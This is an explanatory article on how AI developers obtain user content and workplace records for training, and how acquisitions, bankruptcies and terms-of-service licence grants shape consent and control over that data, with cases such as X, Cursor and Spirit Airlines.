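# Training AI on the user content of acquired platforms: ownership, consent and control of data

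## What user content is and how it enters training

User content is what people write, upload or post on an online platform, such as forum answers, computer code, photographs and video. Since the early 2020s it has also been used to train AI models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models learn from examples, and platforms hold many of them. They include Reddit, a network of discussion forums; Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions; and GitHub, where programmers keep and share code, which Microsoft bought in 2018. Some platform owners train models on this material themselves, while others sell AI developers the right to do so. Many developers have also copied it without asking the platform or the people who posted it. A company that buys a platform normally takes over its servers and everything on them, so people who posted years earlier may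 find that a company they never dealt with now decides how their content is used.

### Public, stored and interaction data

Platforms hold three kinds of data that matter for training, and a promise about one kind often doesn't cover the others. Public user content is anything that any visitor can open, such as a Reddit comment or the code in a public repository (a project's files and the history of changes to them). Private stored content is material on the platform's servers that the user has not published, such as a private repository or a direct message. Interaction data are the record of a person's use of an AI tool, including the prompts they typed, the model's output, the edits they then made, the suggestions they accepted or rejected, and the surrounding context that the tool read in order to answer.

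Under GitHub's rules for Copilot, its AI coding assistant, the same code can be both private stored content and interaction data. GitHub promises not to train on code in private repositories while it is "at rest", meaning stored on its servers. But when a programmer opens a private file with Copilot running, Copilot sends a snippet of the file to a model so it can suggest the next line, and that snippet counts as input to an AI feature. The policy in GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, which took effect in April 2026, allows the company to train on such input from individual accounts unless the user opts out.

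Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, wrote that the company chose the words "at rest" "deliberately", because Copilot does process private code during a session. He lists file names, the repository's structure and the way the user moves around in it, as well as code snippets, among the data GitHub may collect. Making a repository private therefore doesn't fully keep it out of training unless the programmer also opts out or leaves Copilot switched off there.

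*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), a paper on learning from such logs, represents a logged interaction as a triple, *d* = (*x*, *y*, *u*), where *x* is the user's task and its context, *y* is the model's reply, and *u* is the user's next message. For example, a user asks for a function that sorts dates (*x*), the model writes one (*y*), and the user answers that it fails on leap years (*u*). This feedback makes the log valuable to a developer, since a web page from 2015 cannot contain feedback on a model built in 2026. However, some user messages give no reliable basis for changing the model. In coding tools, users often give feedback without words, by accepting a suggestion or typing over it.

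Chatbots produce the same sort of record. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic asked users of consumer plans for its chatbot Claude whether it could train on their conversations, including sessions with its coding tool. It excluded customers on commercial terms, and GitHub likewise excludes Copilot's business and enterprise plans. Someone writing code with these tools can therefore supply training data from a personal account but not from an employer's.

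Private stored content is the hardest kind for developers to get. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has observed that large amounts of valuable data stay on private servers because the holders worry about confidentiality and legal risk.

### What training does with each kind

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the model's output is nonsense. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a program feeds the model passages from a very large body of data. The model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that came next in the passage more likely. If a forum answer reads "restart the router and wait a minute", each token in it contributes a small correction. After trillions of tokens,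 the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and much of what people mean by reasoning.

Post-training follows pre-training and uses smaller, more selective data and feedback. It teaches the model to follow instructions, do particular tasks well and answer in the way people prefer. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a May 2025 report from the U.S. Copyright Office, notes that these terms are useful but imprecise. Despite its name, pre-training often takes orders of magnitude more data and computing power than the rest of training and produces many of the model's abilities. A company can also resume pre-training on a model that another company has already finished. How a developer used a particular set of posts therefore has to be established case by case.

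Public user content is used mainly for pre-training, and a few developers have published enough detail to show how much they use. *daVinci-LLM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the sources for a small open model. They include 4.28 trillion tokens of general web text, 187 billion tokens of code that the team crawled from GitHub, and 20 billion tokens from Stack Exchange, the family of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. The GitHub and Stack Exchange sets together make up less than 3% of a pool of about 7.5 trillion tokens, though the web text may contain more forum pages. Their role was larger than their volume suggests, since the team used both sets at every stage of training. Code of all kinds, some of it machine-written, made up about 10% of the first stage and 30% of a later one.

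Developers can also respect an author's wishes when they choose training data. For a coding model, *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens in which the raw source files came only from public repositories with permissive licences, which allow reuse on few conditions. The corpus also included web pages containing code, but the report describes no licence filter for these. Developers rarely disclose this much. They usually name their main sources but keep the detailed composition private, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains, so nobody outside the large companies can say what share of a leading commercial model's data came from Reddit or GitHub.

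Interaction data mainly serve post-training. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit when the model is confident enough. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, who work on the feature, reported that it handles over 400 million requests a day. They use accepted and rejected suggestions for reinforcement learning, a method that makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. Cursor also uses live sessions in a similar way to train Composer, its model for longer programming tasks, and produces a new version about every five hours. The company does this because programmers are harder to simulate than computers. Training on real sessions removes the error that a simulated user would introduce.

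GitHub followed the same order. Rodriguez wrote that the company trained the first Copilot models on public data and handwritten code samples, and later added the sessions of Microsoft employees. He reported that users then accepted more suggestions in several programming languages. He gave no figures, and the company had an interest in the result, so this is weak evidence of how much ordinary users' sessions improve the models.

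Developers tend to use particular kinds of data in particular phases of training, but nothing technical requires this. Public answers that readers have voted up or down can supply examples of better and worse replies for post-training, and a company could put chat logs into a pre-training corpus if its terms allowed it.

### Three routes to the data

A developer can get user content by owning the platform, paying for access to it, or copying what is public. The OECD's *Mapping relevant data collection mechanisms for AI training*, as outlined by Price (2025) in *Policy Paper*, sets out a more detailed scheme. It distinguishes between data that developers collect directly from people and data they get through third parties. Direct collection includes what a social media company gathers across its other services. Third-party data come through commercial licences, open release or scraping (the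 automated copying of web pages). The scheme also lists voluntary donation, which is still uncommon.

A platform's owner has the widest access to its user content. It has all the public posts and the private stored content, subject to its own promises and the law, and also the interaction data if it runs an AI tool. These are first-party data, meaning data that a company collects on services it owns. A paying developer gets what the platform agrees to provide. In a data licensing deal, such as those Reddit and Stack Overflow have signed, that usually means public posts in a convenient form. Licensed or non-public material appeals to developers because, according to the Copyright Office, it may be of reliable quality and unavailable to competitors.

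Scraping collects only what a visitor could see, but it costs little and has supplied most of the training text for some well-known models. According to the Copyright Office, scraped datasets made up 82% by weight of the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3. A large part came from Common Crawl, an organisation that publishes free copies of the web. Companies often describe such data as "publicly available", which can mislead because it means only that someone could download the material, whether or not the author agreed. One popular collection, the Pile, included 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source.

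A company can also use the terms for its platform accounts to get training data from outside the platform. In autumn 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, planned new commercial terms for business accounts. Cole (2026) reported in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* that the original wording would have let Meta use content from those businesses' own websites to train its products. A news publisher with a Facebook page, for example, would have given Meta permission to copy articles from the publisher's own website. After protests and a temporary injunction from a Norwegian court, Meta suspended the change in November, and its older terms remain in force.

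### Copyright, licence and control of the servers

People who post on a platform usually keep any copyright they held in the post, though an employer often owns code written at work, and many posts contain someone else's material. GitHub's terms include the sentence "You own Your Content", and other companies make similar promises. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) compares the terms of several AI coding services and finds that they differ on, among other things, what the company may do with submitted content. OpenAI's terms let it use content to improve its services. Replit, which hosts applications that users build in the browser, reserves the right to train language models on whatever users publish in public apps. JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, distinguishes more clearly between the user's data and anonymous statistics on how people use its AI.

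Owning content gives users less control than it might seem, because users let the platform use it through a clause called the licence grant. GitHub's grant covers storing, copying and displaying the content, as well as training AI models. Users can still publish the same code elsewhere or license it to others, but they cannot use their copyright to stop anything the licence permits.

The platform also controls the servers, so it decides who may download in bulk, how fast and at what price. This power does not depend on copyright. *PETLP* (2025), a proposal for handling social media data in research, quotes Reddit's rules for outside developers, which forbid them to train a model on Reddit content without Reddit's consent. Under Reddit's terms for its data interface, the developer also needs permission from the rightsholders in the content. A user can consent to the use of their own comments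 but cannot give a developer access to Reddit's data feed.

Whoever controls a site's servers also controls the signals that authors are supposed to use to refuse AI training. European Union law permits automated mining of lawfully accessible content unless the rightholder has reserved that use in a machine-readable way, often through robots.txt, a file listing the pages that crawlers should not visit. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled more than 3.4 million websites on lists of Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains to find out who had written these refusals. Depending on the country, 0.70% to 3.82% of sites had a refusal of AI training in place, and the default settings of platforms and hosting companies accounted for 15% to 78% of the refusals. When a provider turned the refusal on for its customers, 60% to 95% of their sites carried it, compared with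 at most 2.1% when customers had to turn it on themselves.

Lawenda calls this delegated consent. The study covered whole websites, whose owners can at least choose a provider or change a setting. Someone who posts on Reddit or Stack Overflow has no robots.txt file of their own and depends on the platform's.

Readers don't hold the copyright or control the servers, but they may have narrow permissions. On GitHub, for example, making a repository public lets other users view it and make their own copies within the service. An open-source licence that the author attaches can allow far more.

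### Four questions behind the word "consent"

When a company tells its users that they agreed to AI training, it usually means that its terms permitted the use and the users accepted them, which is a matter of contract. Whether the use complies with copyright and privacy law, and whether it is fair to the users, are separate questions. The OECD similarly notes that training data fall under several legal regimes at once, each with its own constraints.

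Copying a protected work infringes copyright unless the copier has permission or a legal exception applies. A platform usually has permission through the licence its users grant. A scraper has no such licence and must rely on an exception. In the United States that exception is fair use, which allows some unlicensed copying depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market. On September 29, 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld a judgment against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had built a legal search tool with material derived from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes it as the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) sharply criticises the decision. The case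 concerned a publisher's own summaries of court opinions and a search tool, so it bears only indirectly on forum posts and general language models.

Privacy law protects the people described in data, regardless of who owns the copyright. It requires a company to have a legal ground for handling personal data, and the available grounds vary by country. In the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom, GitHub relies on legitimate interests, a ground that allows use without consent if the company's interest passes a balancing test against the person's rights. India's data protection act has no such ground. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a company wanting to train on customer data beyond the original consent must, under that act, ask for consent again, anonymise the data so that the act no longer applies, or not train on it. Whether a company may train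 on a database can therefore depend on the country, even when the terms of service are the same.

A use may be legal and still be unfair. Someone who answered programming questions in 2012 accepted terms that let a website display the answers, but could hardly have foreseen a model that would answer in their place. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) calls this the scope problem, meaning that people can consent only to uses they know about. GitHub's partial answer is that models trained on real work get better for every developer, and people who post publicly do expect strangers to learn from them. The strength of that answer depends partly on who keeps the gains, and under GitHub's terms users receive no payment for the rights they grant.

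Some people affected by training on user content never had terms to accept. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) discusses a hypothetical case in which platforms want to sell their users' images to a startup for training, and some of the images show people who have no account on the platform. The uploader's agreement, even if freely given, does not cover those people.

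## What happens to a company's data when the company is sold

When a company that holds user content is sold, the people who posted the content rarely have a say. What the buyer may do with the content depends a good deal on how it makes the purchase. It can gain control of the whole company by buying its shares, or it can buy only selected assets, such as a database. It can also buy from a bankrupt company under court supervision, when creditors are waiting for money and few people remain to object.

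### Shares and assets

In a share purchase, the buyer pays the shareholders and takes their place. The company remains the same legal person and keeps its contracts, including the terms that users accepted. The licence users granted stays in force, the files stay on the same servers, and the company does not have to ask its users anything.

The buyer is still a separate legal person, so it needs a legal ground for using its new subsidiary's data. Privacy policies commonly provide one by letting the company share data with its "affiliates", meaning companies under common ownership. Suppose a photo-sharing site with no affiliates includes this clause in its policy. When users sign up, the clause has almost no effect. If an AI developer buys the site five years later, the clause covers the developer and every other company it owns, even though the policy hasn't changed. Some policies let affiliates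 use data only to run or protect the service, in which case the site would have to amend its terms before the parent could train on the data.

A company's legal duties over user data also continue after it is sold. In May 2022 Twitter agreed to an order that required it to pay $150 million and maintain a privacy programme. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, had accused it of targeting advertising with phone numbers that users had supplied for account security. The order still bound the company after Elon Musk bought it five months later, and in 2023 a federal judge refused the company's request for relief from the order.

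In an asset purchase, the contract lists what passes to the buyer, perhaps a brand, some software and a customer database, and the seller keeps the rest, often including its debts. The seller doesn't own most of its user content. It holds a licence to it, and under American law the holder of a non-exclusive copyright licence generally can't transfer it without the copyright owner's agreement. Platforms therefore write that agreement into their terms with words such as "transferable" and "sublicensable", and many add to their privacy policies that user data may pass to a buyer. Someone who buys an old forum whose terms lack such wording gets the files, but may not get the right to copy them into a training set. Buyers can avoid much of this problem by buying the company's shares instead, or by using a merger in which the purchased company survives as a legal entity.

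### Promises that survive a sale

The FTC first took a public position on these questions in 2000, in the case of Toysmart, a bankrupt online toy retailer majority-owned by Disney. Toysmart had told customers that it would never share their personal information with a third party. It closed in May of that year and offered its customer database for sale, including names, addresses, shopping preferences, and family profiles with children's names and birth dates. The FTC sued in July, arguing that the sale would make the privacy promise deceptive.

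The agency then agreed to a settlement that let Toysmart sell the database only together with the whole website, and only to a company in a related business that agreed to become Toysmart's successor. The buyer would have to keep the old privacy policy and get customers' active consent before using their existing data in a new way. The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. Orson Swindle, who dissented, objected that "never" really means never. Dozens of state attorneys general also opposed the sale, and it didn't happen. Early in 2001 a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

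The FTC commissioners disagreed about whether a buyer of Toysmart would be a third party. If a buyer takes over the whole company and accepts all its obligations, one can argue that the data never left Toysmart. That argument fails for a marketing firm that buys only the customer list, which is why the settlement allowed the data to be sold only with the business.

In 2005, Congress restricted the sale of personal information in bankruptcy. If a bankrupt company had told individuals that it wouldn't transfer their personal information to outsiders, and that policy was in force when the bankruptcy began, the company may sell the information only if the sale fits the policy or a court approves it after a hearing. Before the hearing, the court has a consumer privacy ombudsman appointed, who can advise it on what customers could lose and on less harmful alternatives. The judge can approve the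 sale unless someone shows that it would break another law.

The rule has large gaps. It largely doesn't apply to a company whose policy already mentions transfer in a sale or bankruptcy. It also covers only information that people supplied to get goods or services for personal, family or household use, which excludes an employee's emails and most of what a business customer stores with a software company.

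A court can appoint an ombudsman even when a company's privacy policy permits a sale, as happened in the 2025 bankruptcy of 23andMe, a genetic testing company with data on about 15 million customers. The winning bidder, a nonprofit set up by the company's co-founder, agreed to keep the existing privacy policies. Publicity and pressure from state officials probably influenced that outcome as much as the bankruptcy rule did.

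The main American statement on user data in the sale of a solvent company is a letter that Jessica Rich, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, sent in April 2014, while Facebook was buying the messaging service WhatsApp. WhatsApp had promised its users more privacy than Facebook offered. Rich wrote that WhatsApp had to keep those promises after the sale, and that if it broke them, both companies could be violating the law against deceptive practices. She said the companies needed users' affirmative consent to materially change how they used data WhatsApp had already collected. For data collected later, she recommended that they let users opt out, or at least tell them that they could stop using the service.

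The letter set out a regulator's position, which is weaker than a court ruling. In August 2016 WhatsApp began sharing users' phone numbers and usage information with Facebook, and gave existing users thirty days to refuse the use of the data for advertising. The FTC brought no case over the change. The European Commission fined Facebook €110 million in 2017, but the fine was for giving misleading information during the merger review about whether it could match the two services' accounts.

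Applied to AI training, Rich's distinction would protect posts made before a sale more strongly than posts made after it. But the FTC's reasoning depends on a specific earlier promise, and few platforms promised in 2010 not to train language models on their users' posts, because hardly anyone had thought of it. The FTC would have a much weaker case under an old policy that doesn't mention training than under one that rules it out.

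### X: the posts and the model under one owner

X, formerly Twitter, had made no such promise. On March 28, 2025, Musk merged it with his AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. The all-share deal valued X at $33 billion after debt and xAI at $80 billion. Musk wrote that it would combine "the data, models, compute, distribution and talent" of the two companies. In February 2026 his rocket and satellite company, SpaceX, acquired xAI, including X. This was the platform's third change of ownership in less than four years. The AI unit is now called SpaceXAI.

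xAI already had X's posts before the merger, so the merger changed their use less than Musk's announcement might suggest. X changed its privacy policy in September 2023 to allow AI training on users' data. By July 2024 it had turned on, by default, a setting that let Grok learn from users' posts, and in November 2024 it added AI training to the licence users grant it. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*, notes that Ireland's data protection regulator used emergency court powers against X in August 2024, well before the merger. The regulator opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training the month after the merger.

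Before the merger, X and xAI had separate investors, so the price xAI paid for posts mattered to X's shareholders, and X had some reason to sell the same posts to others. The merger made the posts first-party data for xAI, which makes Grok. In June 2025, X changed its rules to bar outside developers from training foundation or frontier models on its content. Users gained no additional control over their posts, and fewer AI developers could get them lawfully through X.

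### Cursor: a promise and a change of parent

In 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, promised on its data-use page that neither it nor any third party would train on the code of users who had turned on a setting called Privacy Mode. With the setting off, Cursor could keep users' prompts, code snippets and actions in the editor and train its models on them.

On April 21, 2026, SpaceX and Cursor announced a partnership on model training. Under the agreement, SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the collaboration, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026). Within weeks, Cursor staff were visiting xAI's offices to meet its employees, Wayt, Bratton and Woo reported in *Cursor Staff Meet With xAI Employees as Layoffs, Exits Mount*. SpaceX completed the purchase in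 August. Moon (2026) confirmed the $60 billion price in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*.

The legal position changed when SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed in August. From April until then, SpaceX was an outside company, so a clause on sharing data with affiliates couldn't have covered it. Any transfer of users' data would have needed another basis, such as a clause on partners or service providers. After the closing, SpaceX was Cursor's parent. Privacy Mode should protect users equally well before and after the closing, since Cursor had ruled out training both by itself and by third parties, and SpaceX has to be one or the other. The question is harder for sessions outside Privacy Mode. A user who let Cursor train "its" models in 2025 would have thought of the models inside the editor, and it is debatable whether Grok became one of them when SpaceX bought the company.

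Public statements contain little information about the data used to train the Grok models. In its announcement of August 14, Cursor (2026) described Grok 4.6, released that week, as an early look at what the two companies could build together. Cursor gave faster model training as the partnership's aim and cited the benefit of SpaceX's large stock of chips, but did not describe the training data. In *Four months before the deal closed, the data was already moving*, the blogger onyxdigital asked both companies what kinds of data made up the trillions of tokens used to train an earlier joint model, Grok 4.5, whether the data included code from paying business customers, and whether anyone could opt out between April and August. The blogger claims more in the post's title than they could know, but the questions are the right ones.

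The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*, published in October, reported that engineers at Cursor had discovered "a potential problem" in the weeks before SpaceX introduced Grok Bot, a personal AI agent, in August. Cursor was developing Grok Bot for SpaceX while the purchase was still under way, and its staff looked into whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for use in training. The fact that staff investigated indicates that people inside Cursor thought such a transfer was possible, but it doesn't establish that confidential data reached SpaceX or that any Grok model was trained on it.

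Journalists had documented a different lapse at SpaceX's AI unit a month before the purchase closed. The unit's own coding tool, Grok Build, was uploading users' projects to the company's cloud storage. In one test, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), it sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, roughly 26,000 times as much. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* added that the tool uploaded unencrypted files of passwords and access keys, as well as projects' full histories, without asking developers first. SpaceXAI deleted the data, but Axios noted that customers had no clear way to verify this and that nobody outside the company knew how many of them were affected. The incident didn't involve Cursor's users and isn't evidence of training, but it is relevant to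 acquisitions because a subsidiary's data may become subject to the practices of a less careful owner.

Old data can also cause harm long after a sale, even when nobody breaks a promise. Cursor had shared records of coding sessions, most of them from 2025, with Fireworks, an outside company that helped it train and run models. All came from sessions outside Privacy Mode, so Cursor had permission to train on them. In autumn 2026 an attacker copied the records using a key that Fireworks had exposed. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explained in November that a few of them still contained users' access credentials, which Cursor's redaction had missed. The attacker used these credentials to reach some of the company's internal tools. Fewer than 0.05% of users outside Privacy Mode had session records exposed, but when a company redacts millions of records, even a few misses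 can cause harm.

OpenAI, which supplied models to Cursor, had a negotiated contract with a notice period, so it could respond when SpaceX acquired Cursor. On August 28 it gave notice that it would end the contract, proposing November 12 as the last day. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, since Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it. OpenAI competes with SpaceX's AI unit, so its motives may be mixed. A programmer who distrusts the new owner can leave Cursor or switch on Privacy Mode, but neither step by itself takes back the data Cursor has already collected.

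### Spirit Airlines: selling the records without the business

Spirit, a low-cost American airline, stopped flying in May 2026, leaving about 17,000 people without work. In August it auctioned its internal records as a separate asset. Google won with a bid of $10 million, beating a $7.5 million bid from Mercor, a company that supplies training data and human experts to AI developers. The records consisted of roughly 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, along with calendars, spreadsheets, business records and internal software. According to Law360's *Google To Pay $10M For Spirit Airlines Data To Help AI Models*, Google intended to use the anonymised material to improve its language models and other products.

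Google's $10 million payment works out to 1.67 US cents for each of the 600 million messages. *公司倒闭后，如何靠卖员工数据赚钱* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅, gives the same figure. The true price per message was lower, because the payment also covered spreadsheets and software. By the same calculation, Mercor's bid comes to 1.25 cents per message. Google's payment amounts to about $590 for each of the 17,000 people who lost their jobs, though none of it was earmarked for them. It would cover about 0.11 per cent of the roughly $9 billion that Spirit owed when it entered bankruptcy.

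The Association of Flight Attendants objected in court a few days after the auction, though it didn't try to stop the sale. Hong (2026) reported in *'Adding insult to injury'* that the union complained the privacy design was "consumer-facing" while the contents were "disproportionately employee-facing". The sale excluded passenger files, frequent-flyer data, information about "a consumer" and whatever counts as personal data under the applicable laws. This wording protects employees less than it seems to, because most American state privacy laws don't cover people in their role as employees, though California's does. The 2005 bankruptcy rule has the same gap. Google replied that it would receive no personal information, since a third party would de-identify everything first. 虎嗅 noted that under the original terms, Google would choose and pay that third party.

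The union also said the de-identification might preserve "referential integrity across the data set". De-identification software can delete a name wherever it appears, or replace it each time with the same code, which keeps the person's records linked. If Maria Lopez becomes Employee 4471 in every email, roster and chat, a reader can tell that the same person was on a late flight into Fort Lauderdale, argued with a supervisor and asked for leave in March. Anyone who knows one of these facts about Lopez can learn the others.

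Users can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed from data. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries with users' names replaced by numbers. Reporters from the *New York Times* soon traced user 4417749 to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia through her searches about her town and people with her surname.

Removing the links would make the records safer but much less useful. Google wants to train agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, and for this a developer needs to see who asked for what, who answered and how the matter ended. The links that let an agent learn from a chain of messages also make the people in it recognisable. More thorough redaction, such as shuffling dates, making places less specific and dropping rare events, can reduce this conflict but can't remove it, because each step takes away some of what the buyer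 paid for.

The union won most of what it asked for. It withdrew its objection on November 9, after Google agreed to exclude employees' health and medical data, alcohol and drug test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. An independent assessor, whom the union would help choose, must review the de-identified data. Google also agreed not to try to identify anyone. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on November 17, holding that the procedures comply with data protection law (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*). Constantin had written in September that a later counterbid topped Google's offer, but the judge approved the sale to Google, for $10 million.

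Excluding categories of records is probably the strongest of these protections, since nobody can trace a drug test that isn't in the data. But it works best for separate files, and people also mention illnesses and disciplinary hearings in ordinary emails. Software will have to find those passages among 600 million messages, and the assessor will presumably have to check a sample. The promise not to re-identify people binds Google and is hard for outsiders to verify. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that someone always finds an opening when others copy, license or breach a dataset like this. He sells privacy tools, but the Cursor theft fits his description, since the attacker took data that Cursor had lawfully shared with a supplier.

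The employees who gained these protections had a union with lawyers, and 121 members of Congress had criticised the deal. The flight attendants filed their objection while Spirit still owed them holiday and sick pay. Sara Nelson, the union's president, called the sale of their data "adding insult to injury".

### The trade in failed startups' records

Most companies that close have no union and attract no attention from Congress. A market in their records grew quickly in 2026 because AI developers want examples of how people work, which public websites rarely contain. 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a report by a Chinese financial news agency, gives the example of a support ticket recording that an employee can't log in, engineers' discussion of the cause in the chat program Slack, an email with the solution, and the corrected code on GitHub. A model can learn from these records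 how to fix a fault. Developers use them to build reinforcement learning gyms, which are simulated workplaces where an agent practises tasks. According to Gizmodo, one of the tasks is planning a birthday celebration for a colleague. Futurism's *Whale Fall* cites a report that Anthropic was considering spending $1 billion on such gyms in a year.

The best account of the trade in startup data is an October 2026 MIT Technology Review article, which Newsroom America summarised in *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). SimpleClosure, a firm that helps startups shut down, opened a service called Asset Hub in April to sell their code and records. It had handled more than 150 deals by October and expected to return over $10 million to startups by the end of the year. Its chief executive, Dori Yona, said 47% of the company's deals include code or data. Keelan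 Miskell, who closed a cryptocurrency startup, received about $25,000 for its code. He expected perhaps $15,000 more for what his team had stored in Google, Slack, the note-taking tool Notion and the design tool Figma.

Demand is growing too. Protege, which helps companies prepare internal data for sale, handled at least $100 million of data deals in the first part of 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025, according to 财联社. Nick Heiner, who leads the building of gyms at the data company Surge AI, told MIT Technology Review that one startup's Slack archive can be more valuable than all of another's chats, emails and calendars if its conversations are varied and detailed. No company has published a test of how much real records improve an agent compared with alternatives such as invented workplaces. Prices therefore reflect what developers hope agents will learn from the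 records, and they may fall if agents learn less than expected.

Companies that haven't failed also receive offers for their data. Warmly, a startup that makes AI agents, announced in late June that the software company HubSpot would acquire it. Eight days later, its chief executive, Max Greenwald, received an email from Mercor offering up to $300,000 for Warmly's Slack messages, code, project files and transcripts of staff meetings. Similar approaches followed, and he refused them all. Constantin, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that SpaceX had held informal internal discussions about buying the customer and business records of failing or closed startups to train its models. The discussions might not lead to any purchase.

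The employees who wrote the messages almost certainly never agreed, in the ordinary sense, to their sale. Someone who joined a ten-person startup in 2021 probably signed a contract giving the company the rights in their work, and perhaps a policy warning that managers could read messages on company accounts. As Slack's customer, the company also controls the contents of its workspace, so it may not need the staff's permission to sell them. The staff are therefore in a weaker position than Reddit's users, who at least clicked through the platform's user terms.

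A seller can answer that the messages were always the company's property, that founders and investors who lost money deserve to recover some of it, and that de-identification removes the harm. The property argument has force for code but less for chats, where people also complain, joke and mention a sick child. Chats also include customers and job applicants who never worked for the company. An employee who agrees that a manager may read a message has not agreed that a stranger may buy it. De-identification is harder in a small firm. If a startup had one accountant, replacing her name with a number hides very little from anyone who worked there.

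No federal law bans employers from selling workers' data, but Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor, told MIT Technology Review that employers should get workers' express consent first. Greg Ewing, a lawyer, called such data "legally radioactive", which suggests that buyers take on risks too. A startup may have promised its customers confidentiality, and those promises can outlast the startup if the buyer knew of them. The money from a sale usually goes to senior creditors and investors, with nothing set aside for the people who wrote the messages.

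A company that is closing could ask its staff for permission to sell their messages, since it still has their addresses. It could leave out the messages of anyone who refused, though this would create gaps in the conversations it wants to sell. Warmly's staff messages were not sold because Greenwald turned down the offers. Once HubSpot owns Warmly, HubSpot will presumably make that decision.

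## Whether accepting the terms of service counts as consent

People who post on a platform have accepted its terms of service, and the platform relies on that acceptance when it trains AI on their content or sells access to it. Most terms permit a wide range of uses, but it is less clear whether users who clicked "I agree" consented to all of them, especially when the company changed the terms after they joined.

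### What the words of a licence grant permit

A website needs permission to store a copyrighted post and show it to readers, which it gets through the licence grant in its terms of service. Users typically grant the company a worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free, sublicensable licence to use, copy, modify and distribute their content "to provide and improve our services". Lawyers chose most of these words with ordinary hosting in mind, but each also affects training.

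"Worldwide" matters because copyright law differs by country. A photograph posted in Lisbon may pass through servers in Ireland and Virginia, and the platform needs permission for the copy in each place. A worldwide license also allows a company to build its training set wherever computing is cheapest.

A "non-exclusive" license lets users publish their content elsewhere and keep the right to sue for infringement, which American law gives only to copyright owners and exclusive licensees. "Royalty-free" means that the platform owes users nothing, whatever it earns from the content. In 2010 those earnings came mostly from advertisements beside the posts, but the term applies equally to fees from AI developers.

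A "sublicensable" license lets the platform pass its permission on to others, such as newspapers that embed posts and contractors that store them. A data licensing deal depends on the same term, because without it the developer buying access would have to rely on an exception such as fair use.

The verbs in a platform's terms of service are usually broad enough to cover AI training. A developer copies a post when it downloads the file, again when it cleans the text and converts it into tokens, and again when it loads the tokens for training. Permission to "copy" covers these steps, and permission to "use" covers nearly anything.

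Most disputes are about the licence's stated purpose, "to provide and improve our services". Platforms trained spam filters and search rankings on users' posts long before chatbots existed, and few people would deny that a spam filter improves a forum. Training a chatbot that the same company sells to law firms fits this purpose only if "our services" means everything the company offers. Many terms define it that broadly, so the licence covers more uses whenever the company launches or buys another product, even if the wording stays the same. Google's 2012 terms limited the licence to operating, promoting and improving its services and developing new ones.

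Licences also differ in how long they last. Facebook's ends when the company deletes the content from its systems, while other platforms ask for a perpetual and irrevocable licence. This difference matters less for training than it seems, because the end of a licence stops further copying but does not change a model already trained on the content.

### Twitter's grant before and after generative AI

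The Platform Governance Archive, a project at the University of Bremen, collects large platforms' past policies so that researchers can compare them. Twitter also published its old terms. The 2009 version let the company "use, copy, reproduce, process, adapt, modify, publish, transmit, display and distribute" users' posts in any media or distribution methods "now known or later developed". In a plain-language note beside the clause, Twitter explained that users were authorising it to make their tweets available to the rest of the world and to let others do the same. Later versions added a right to "provide, promote, and improve" the service, but none of them mentioned machine learning.

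X's terms that took effect on November 15, 2024 kept the verbs from the earlier licence and added that it includes "training of our machine learning and artificial intelligence models", generative or otherwise. X can call this a clarification, since the earlier terms already included "process" and "improve". A user can answer that the plain-language note described publishing, and that nobody reading it in 2009 would have expected their posts to be used to train a chatbot.

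American courts have faced this problem with earlier technologies and reached different results. In 1998 the federal appeals court in New York held that a 1939 licence to use Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* in a Disney film was broad enough to cover videocassettes. In 2002 the same court let stand an order refusing to treat a publisher's right to print novels "in book form" as a right to sell them as e-books. The judges looked at how broad the wording was and what the parties could have expected when they signed.

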